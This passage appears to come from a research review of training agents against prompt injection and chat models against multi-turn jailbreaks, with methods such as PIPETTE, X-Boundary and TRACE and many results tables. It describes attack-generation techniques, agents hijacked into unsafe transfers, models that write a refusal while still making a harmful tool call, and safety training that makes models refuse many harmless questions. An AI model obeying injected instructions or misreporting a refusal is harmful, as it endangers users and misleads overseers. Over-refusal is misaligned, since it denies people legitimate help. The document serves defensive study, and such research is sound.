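The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each entry goes into each explanation. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the explanations, and the second penalises recipes with many ingredients. (The method also limits the length of each entry.)

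When a new attack arrives, the software finds the entries that best rebuild its explanation. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries account for the way the attack works. After rescaling, this gives an explainability score, $\text{ES}$, between 0 for an unfamiliar strategy and 1 for a familiar one. The attacker receives an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{coverage}}=A\,(1-\text{ES}),$$

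where $A$ is 1 if the attack worked. An attack that fails earns nothing for originality, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. A familiar attack that works still earns the ordinary reward for success, but almost none of this one. Every 25 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary with the newly found strategies, which then stop counting as new.

He and colleagues tested their suspicion about the older generators by building dictionaries from each generator's growing collection and checking how well the dictionaries explained ChatInject's attacks, which were new to all the generators. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or gradually fell after the first two rebuilds, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

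This supports the explanation, but the score measures coverage imperfectly. A collection that only grows can't lose a strategy, so a falling score must partly reflect how the software builds the dictionary. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out rare ones. They haven't compared the grader's ratings with human judgement, and they trained PIPETTE's attacker on those ratings, which may give it an advantage.

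### How PIPETTE trains the agent

After collecting the attacks, PIPETTE trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the model learns from 384 of its own worked examples to check two things before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains instructions, and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Outside text may supply an account number for a payment the user wants, but it may not add a payment.

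Reinforcement learning follows, with clean tasks making up a quarter of the cases. The agent earns the reward $U(1-A)$ and a smaller one if a judge finds that it made both checks. It also gets feedback on each token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes at each step. During training the developers know exactly which text is the injection, so they can ask the model how probable each token $y_j$ would be under two opposite hints:

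$$r_{\text{token}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^-,y_{<j})}.$$

Here $H$ is everything the agent has read and done so far, including the injection, and $y_{<j}$ is what it has just written. The hint $z^+$ tells it to ignore the injection, and $z^-$ tells it to obey. If a token that starts the attacker's transfer has a probability of 2% with the first hint and 40% with the second, its score is about −3. Training discourages that specific token, which the reward for the whole attempt can't do. The software subtracts the average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and multiplies it by 0.1, so this feedback only adjusts the main reward.

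On Qwen3-4B, the plain reward $U(1-A)$ alone cut ChatInject's ASR from 46.19% to 3.57%. Adding the two checks lowered it to 2.38% and raised utility under attack from 45.48% to 56.90%. Adding the feedback on tokens lowered the ASR to 1.43% and raised clean utility from 60.82% to 64.95%, which is four more tasks out of 97.

### Results on other benchmarks

He and colleagues trained four models on AgentDyn and tested them on AgentDojo and ASB. For each benchmark, the ASR is an average over five fixed attacks. An arrow leads from the result before training to the result after it:

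| Model | Fixed ASR, AgentDojo | Fixed ASR after training, ASB | Clean utility, AgentDojo | Utility under fixed attack, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.29% → 0.48% | 0.70% | 61.9% → 64.9% | 44.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.48% → 0.43% | 0.50% | 40.2% → 41.2% | 33.1% → 39.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.71% → 0.48% | 0.55% | 93.8% → 92.8% | 79.0% → 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.29% → 2.24% | 1.75% | 50.5% → 49.5% | 25.0% → 24.2% |

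Three of the four models had an average ASR under 1% on both benchmarks, and gpt-oss-20b came close. Clean utility changed by at most three tasks out of 97, so the trained agents weren't resisting attacks by giving up on their tasks. With PromptGuard in front of Qwen3-4B, ChatInject succeeded 0.24% of the time, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the attacked user tasks, compared with 58.10% for PIPETTE's agent.

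Fixed attacks barely distinguish PIPETTE from earlier training methods. SecOPD, which trains a model to act as it would on the clean text, brought the ASR of Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo down to 0.52%. Attacks that adapt show a clearer difference. TAP had up to 250 attempts at each of the 40 cases, and the genetic search had up to 248:

| Model and training | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search |
|---|---|---|
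| Llama 3.1 8B, no added training | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added training | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no added training | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Training reduced the genetic search's successes against gpt-oss-20b from 37 in 40 cases to 4, a drop far too large to be chance. With Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE's agent completed the user's task in 90.0% of cases under the genetic search, down from 97.5% before training. The 97.5% includes cases where the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted.

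### How strong the tests were

He and colleagues picked 40 cases in which a fixed attack had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B, rather than a random sample, to avoid wasting resource-intensive searches on hopeless cases. This makes the test harder than average, at least for models with similar weaknesses. The sample is also small, so four successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

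The attacker in PIPETTE's test was weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and another of about the same size judged them. Stronger attackers can do much better, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found when they replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and 800 attempts for their genetic search on AgentDojo. PIPETTE's score on Qwen3.6-27B was lower than SecPO's (5.0% against 8.8%), but this doesn't show that PIPETTE is more secure, because SecPO's test was tougher.

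Both searches learned from PIPETTE's responses, but their instructions contained nothing about its design. An attacker who knew about the two checks could try to make a transfer look like something the user had already authorised. PIPETTE also attacks the model only before training, so it can't find weaknesses that appear afterwards.

The role of variety is harder to settle, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest as well as the most varied. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, again with the highest ASR from the three test attacks:

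| Attack generator | Training cases broken | Attacks collected | ASR after reinforcement learning | ASR after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

The best evidence that variety helps is the comparison with PISmith. PIPETTE collected only 16% more attacks and broke nearly the same share of cases, yet 8 of the 40 test cases failed after training on its attacks, compared with 19 after the same reinforcement learning on PISmith's. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, but the generators also sampled attacks differently, and the texts may have differed in strength. A fairer test would train on equally large samples from each collection, drawn from the same cases. SecPO achieved large gains without any dictionary of strategies, by searching hard for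 strong attacks.

Of the five gaps between training and later attacks, the experiment crosses some more fully than others:

| Gap | Did the tests cross it? |
|---|---|
| New wording | Yes. The test attacks used other templates or text written during the search. |
| New strategy | Partly. Nobody removed a whole strategy from the training data, so the generators may have found some of the same ones. |
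| New tasks and tools | Mostly. The tasks were all new, but AgentDyn shares its email, calendar, banking and file tools with AgentDojo. |
| An attacker who adapts | Yes, for a small attacker model with about 250 attempts. |
| A different kind of attack | No. All the tests used indirect injection. |

Other training experiments have gone further on the last of these. SecPO's training contained only text, but Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B with instructions written onto images. An adaptive attack with up to 1,600 attempts never succeeded, but it succeeded at least 77% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still became over 30% more robust to them. They tested it on known jailbreaks from 2024 without changing them, so the result gives little evidence of how the model would handle a user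 who adapts over several messages.

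## Training chat models on synthesised multi-turn attacks

Developers can fine-tune a chat model on synthesised attack conversations in which a refusal replaces the harmful answer. They hope the model will then also resist conversations written by other attackers. Most published experiments use small open models. In these experiments, training often protects against several attacks at once, but persistent attackers still succeed, and the trained models refuse many more harmless requests.

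### SafeMTData against XGuard-Train

Rahman and colleagues compared SafeMTData, which came from ActorAttack, with XGuard-Train, which came from their own X-Teaming. They trained three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first version learned only from Tulu-Mix, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The other two learned from Tulu-Mix combined with either SafeMTData or 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. Both attacks then tried to break all six models:

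| Model and training | ASR, X-Teaming | ASR, ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary data | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| Llama, with SafeMTData | 93.7% (larger budget) | 8.9% |
| Llama, with XGuard-Train | 52.2% (larger budget) | 18.9% |
| Qwen, ordinary data | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen, with SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen, with XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each dataset protected best against the attack that had produced it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData fits ActorAttack too closely.

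SafeMTData seems to have made Llama easier for X-Teaming to break, but the attack budgets probably differed. X-Teaming had its full budget of 50 plans, with up to ten messages each, against the two safety-trained Llama models. The paper's table doesn't mark the 80.5% for ordinary data that way, so it presumably comes from the usual ten plans of seven messages.

The paper's text reports lower X-Teaming success rates for the same two models, 49.1% for the one trained on SafeMTData and 22.6% for the one trained on XGuard-Train. These rates probably come from attacks with the usual number of tries. If so, both datasets did protect Llama against X-Teaming, and giving the attacker more tries roughly doubled its success rate against each model.

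The paper's headline claim, a 28.3% improvement over SafeMTData, follows from the figures in the text. Averaged over the two attacks, the ASR is 29.0% with SafeMTData and 20.8% with XGuard-Train, and

$$\frac{29.0-20.8}{29.0}\approx 28.3\%.$$

The table's averages, 51.3% and 35.6%, give a relative improvement of about 31%. The improvement is similar either way, but the remaining risk is much higher in the table.

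The Qwen results are easier to interpret because none of them is marked as using a larger budget. Training on SafeMTData barely affected X-Teaming's success rate, while training on XGuard-Train roughly halved it. XGuard-Train lowered ActorAttack's ASR by three points on Qwen, compared with 25 on Llama. How well training on one generator's data protected against the other generator's attacks therefore depended on the model.

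XGuard-Train's advantage may come from its size rather than its variety. The sample of 14,000 conversations was about eight times the size of SafeMTData, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. PIPETTE's results suggest that variety helps against injected instructions, but they don't fully rule out size as the explanation.

### Newer attacks

X-Teaming's success against models trained on SafeMTData may be due as much to persistence as to unfamiliar strategies. Crescendo, which works differently from ActorAttack, succeeded only 12.0% of the time against a Llama 3 8B model trained on SafeMTData, compared with a reported 60.0% against the original model.

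*Not All Turns Matter* gives each attacker one attempt per request and about five messages. One of the attacks, MUSE-A, searches a tree of possible conversations. Another, TRACE, is a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would give every message in a successful attack the same credit. TRACE instead removes one earlier exchange at a time and asks the target to answer the final message again. If $r(y)$ is the harmfulness of the original answer and $r(y_{-t})$ is the harmfulness without exchange $t$, that exchange's credit is

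$$c_t=r(y)-r(y_{-t}).$$

An exchange that the attack could do without gets a credit near zero.

These are the success rates against Qwen2.5 7B, which match whole numbers of successes on the 159 HarmBench requests, except for TRACE's average of 87.8%:

| Added training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% |
| SafeMTData | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% |
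| TRACE's training method | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% |

SafeMTData again did best against ActorAttack, but it also cut MUSE-A's success by four-fifths and TRACE's by two-thirds. These results are better evidence of generalisation than the X-Teaming results alone. MUSE-D, a training method from the same project as MUSE-A, generalised less well. The 28.3% success rate for TRACE may still understate the risk if the attacker practised only on the original Qwen, since an attacker could also learn from the trained model's refusals.

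TRACE's own training method uses the credit scores to find earlier messages that helped an attack succeed, then teaches the model to respond to them more carefully, before the conversation reaches an openly harmful request. Training on these earlier messages made almost no measurable difference. The three attacks succeeded on 25, 3 and 15 of the 159 requests with it, and on 28, 2 and 16 without it. Most of the protection evidently came from training on the final, harmful step.

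A model trained to resist an attack can remain vulnerable to it. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang et al., 2026) studies a multi-turn attack that presents harmful requests as academic work. The paper uses this attack to create training conversations in which the model discusses the academic material but withholds harmful details. Fine-tuning on these conversations reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% on Qwen3 8B and from 83% to 74% on Llama 3 8B.

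Hung and colleagues based the training conversations on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100, so the training seems to have covered the same requests as the test. That overlap would make the test easier for the defence. The test was still hard in another way, because the standard attack allows up to six conversations about each request and eight versions of each harmful message, and a model that refuses most of these can still count as broken.

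None of these experiments used human attackers, who in 2024 broke defences that had resisted automated attacks.

### The cost to ordinary use

In SafeMTData, conversations about sensitive subjects end in refusals, so a model trained on them may learn to refuse the subject instead of the harmful request. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training models on SafeMTData and then asking them harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how a drug damages the body.

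The X-Boundary paper compares five ways of using the data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the refusals directly, and DPO teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Gradient ascent makes harmful answers less probable without supplying a replacement. Circuit breaking changes the model's internal representations of harmful text, the lists of numbers it computes while processing that text. X-Boundary, the paper's own method, builds on circuit breaking.

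Over-refusal in the table is the average of four tests:

| Training | Llama 3 8B: ActorAttack | Llama 3 8B: Crescendo | Llama 3 8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: ActorAttack | Qwen2.5 7B: Crescendo | Qwen2.5 7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5% | 34.0% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 8.0% | 37.2% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 46.7% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 22.8% |
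| Gradient ascent | 38.5% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 38.0% | 12.0% | 70.4% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 14.8% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 11.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to use SafeMTData. It cut ActorAttack's success by two-thirds or more, but the models then refused about four to six times as many harmless questions as before. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the models refusing anything that looks sensitive.

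Training on attack conversations can also affect skills unrelated to safety. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was 70% after training on ordinary data, 63% with XGuard-Train and 33% with SafeMTData. Llama lost at most two points. The drop to 33% doesn't seem typical of SafeMTData and may be due more to that particular training run than to the data, because two other groups trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B on SafeMTData and found much smaller drops. Lu and colleagues measured a fall from 80.7% to 76.4%, and *Not All Turns Matter* reports one from 86.5% to 81.0%.

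Training on multi-turn conversations also doesn't reliably protect against single-prompt attacks. *Not All Turns Matter* reports that training on SafeMTData lowered the success rate of a well-known family of jailbreak prompts from 32.3% to 12.7%. But on WildGuard, another collection of prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 36.4% to 41.8% for disguised requests and from 3.9% to 9.0% for plain ones. Rahman and colleagues found that training Qwen on XGuard-Train also slightly raised both WildGuard rates. Developers who train on conversations therefore still need to include single prompts in the training data.

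### How X-Boundary separates harmful from harmless text

Lu and colleagues argue that models over-refuse because the representations of harmful text lie close to those of harmless text that looks similar. A method that disrupts the harmful representations therefore disrupts some of the harmless ones too. X-Boundary tries to move the two kinds of representation apart while training the model to resist attacks.

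Write $R(x)$ for the representation of text $x$ in the model being trained and $R_0(x)$ for its representation in the original model. The training examples include harmful questions with harmful answers ($x_h$), refusals of harmful questions ($x_r$), and harmless lookalikes with helpful answers ($x_b$). The first part of the loss erases harmful representations:

$$L_{\text{erase}}=\operatorname{mean}\,\max\bigl(0,\cos(R(x_h),R_0(x_h))\bigr).$$

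The cosine between two representations is 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction, which makes it harder for the model to continue with a harmful answer.

The next part keeps refusals away from the lookalikes:

$$L_{\text{separate}}=\operatorname{mean}\,\max\bigl(0,\cos(R(x_r),R_0(x_b))\bigr).$$

This loss uses refusals because Lu and colleagues expect the representations of most harmful text to end up near those of refusals. If the representations of a refusal and a harmless lookalike have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the pair adds 0.6 to the loss. It adds nothing once the two representations are at right angles.

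The last part preserves everything the model should still be able to do:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert R(x)-R_0(x)\rVert.$$

The preservation part covers ordinary text, the lookalikes and the refusals, and it grows as their representations drift from the original ones. The erasing and separating parts carry more weight early in training, and the weight then shifts towards preservation.

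X-Boundary gave almost the same protection as circuit breaking, with less than half the over-refusal. On the hardest of the four over-refusal tests for Llama, it still raised the refusal rate on harmless questions from 13.7% to 28.7%. Some of the benefit may come from training the model on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, which also helped the detector PIGuard, rather than from the separating loss.

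Lu and colleagues tested X-Boundary only on attacks from 2024, and three of these researchers had also worked on ActorAttack, which supplied the training data. Song and colleagues later tested X-Boundary on MultiBreak, whose conversations come from different generators. It reduced the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. Another defence, NBF-LLM, reduced it to 24.0%, and reduced the ASR on GPT-4.1 mini from 71.0% to 19.4%.

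This is encouraging evidence that X-Boundary works against attacks it wasn't trained on, but the comparison favours the defence. Song and colleagues chose MultiBreak's fixed conversations because they had succeeded against undefended models, so almost any change to the target model would make some of them fail.

The defences worked particularly well against requests about breaking into computers. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved medical, legal and financial advice, adult content or harmful speech. Training may be weaker on these subjects, though some of these attacks may again have counted as successes only because a strict judge labelled ordinary answers harmful.

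### Training the attacker and the defender together

Once a model has learned to refuse every conversation in a fixed dataset, the data no longer show where it is still weak. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by alternately training an attacker and a defender with reinforcement learning.

The attacker first practises with single prompts against a frozen defender, then moves on to conversations of several turns. After that, the two models alternate, with one frozen while the other learns. The defender's reward depends on the kind of request:

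$$r=\begin{cases}1-A & \text{if the request is harmful,}\\ H & \text{if it is harmless.}\end{cases}$$

Here $A$ and $H$ are the scores for the attack's success and for a helpful answer. A defender that refused everything would get the full reward on harmful requests but none on harmless ones. If half the requests were harmless and both scores ran from 0 to 1, its average reward would be 0.5. The reward therefore penalises over-refusal during training, whereas SafeMTData's refusals alone do not.

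How well this training works depends on which strategies the attacker finds. If the attacker keeps rewording one strategy, as PIPETTE suggests older generators did, the defender will mostly learn to resist that strategy. The choice of harmless requests also matters, because easy questions about cooking would do little to teach a model to tell a harmful request from an innocent one on the same subject.

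### From refusing in chat to refusing with tools

When the same model works as an agent, a user can ask it to carry out a harmful task rather than describe one. Refusing is still the right response, but an agent can also fail by making a harmful tool call while its text stays polite and safe.

In 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues warned that chat models trained to refuse harmful requests could become less safe when operating a web browser. Newer experiments compare chat and browser use more closely.

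For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in a chat version and two versions with tools, one of which was worded to pressure the model. The tools could, for example, transfer money, retrieve a patient's records or change a student's grade. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data or left out a required approval. The software recorded the calls without running them.

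These are the results without the added pressure:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen3 made an unsafe tool call for more than half of the requests it had refused in chat. Its rate for all harmful requests was only slightly higher, so its refusals in chat barely predicted what it would do with tools. Qwen3 and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen3 was more than twice as likely as Llama to make an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused there.

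Command R7B looks much safer mostly because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Even for harmless requests, it used a tool just 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

The gap may come partly from the wording, because the tool versions named the tools to use and the chat versions didn't mention them. A stronger safety reminder in the system prompt narrowed the gap for every model. The share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but for Qwen3 it was still 39%, down from 63%.

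Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by measuring a refusal signal, which is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. The calls that models still made were usually unsafe, so a weak refusal signal explains only part of the problem.

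In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training on written refusals changes tool use. They gave seven open models a web address, a tool for reading the page and one of 296 harmful requests. Before any extra training, 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, so someone reading only the text would have thought the model had declined.

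They then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the training examples contained a tool call, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell substantially:

| Model | Harmful requests with a call, before training | Fall after training |
|---|---|---|
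| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 19.6 points |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 54.8 points |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 61.5 points |

These models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Refusals learned in chat can therefore carry over to tool use, even from a very small dataset, though about 28% to 51% of harmful requests still led to a tool call.

The evidence is limited to one training run per model and a tool that only reads a page. Reading a page does less harm than sending money, and may be acceptable even when the request behind it is not. The training also used single requests, not the multi-turn conversations in SafeMTData or XGuard-Train, so the results don't show whether a model trained on those would refuse a harmful task that takes many tool calls.

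The same recipe worked badly on the other four models. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but used the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Qwen2.5 7B got stuck repeating the beginning of a tool call. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests.
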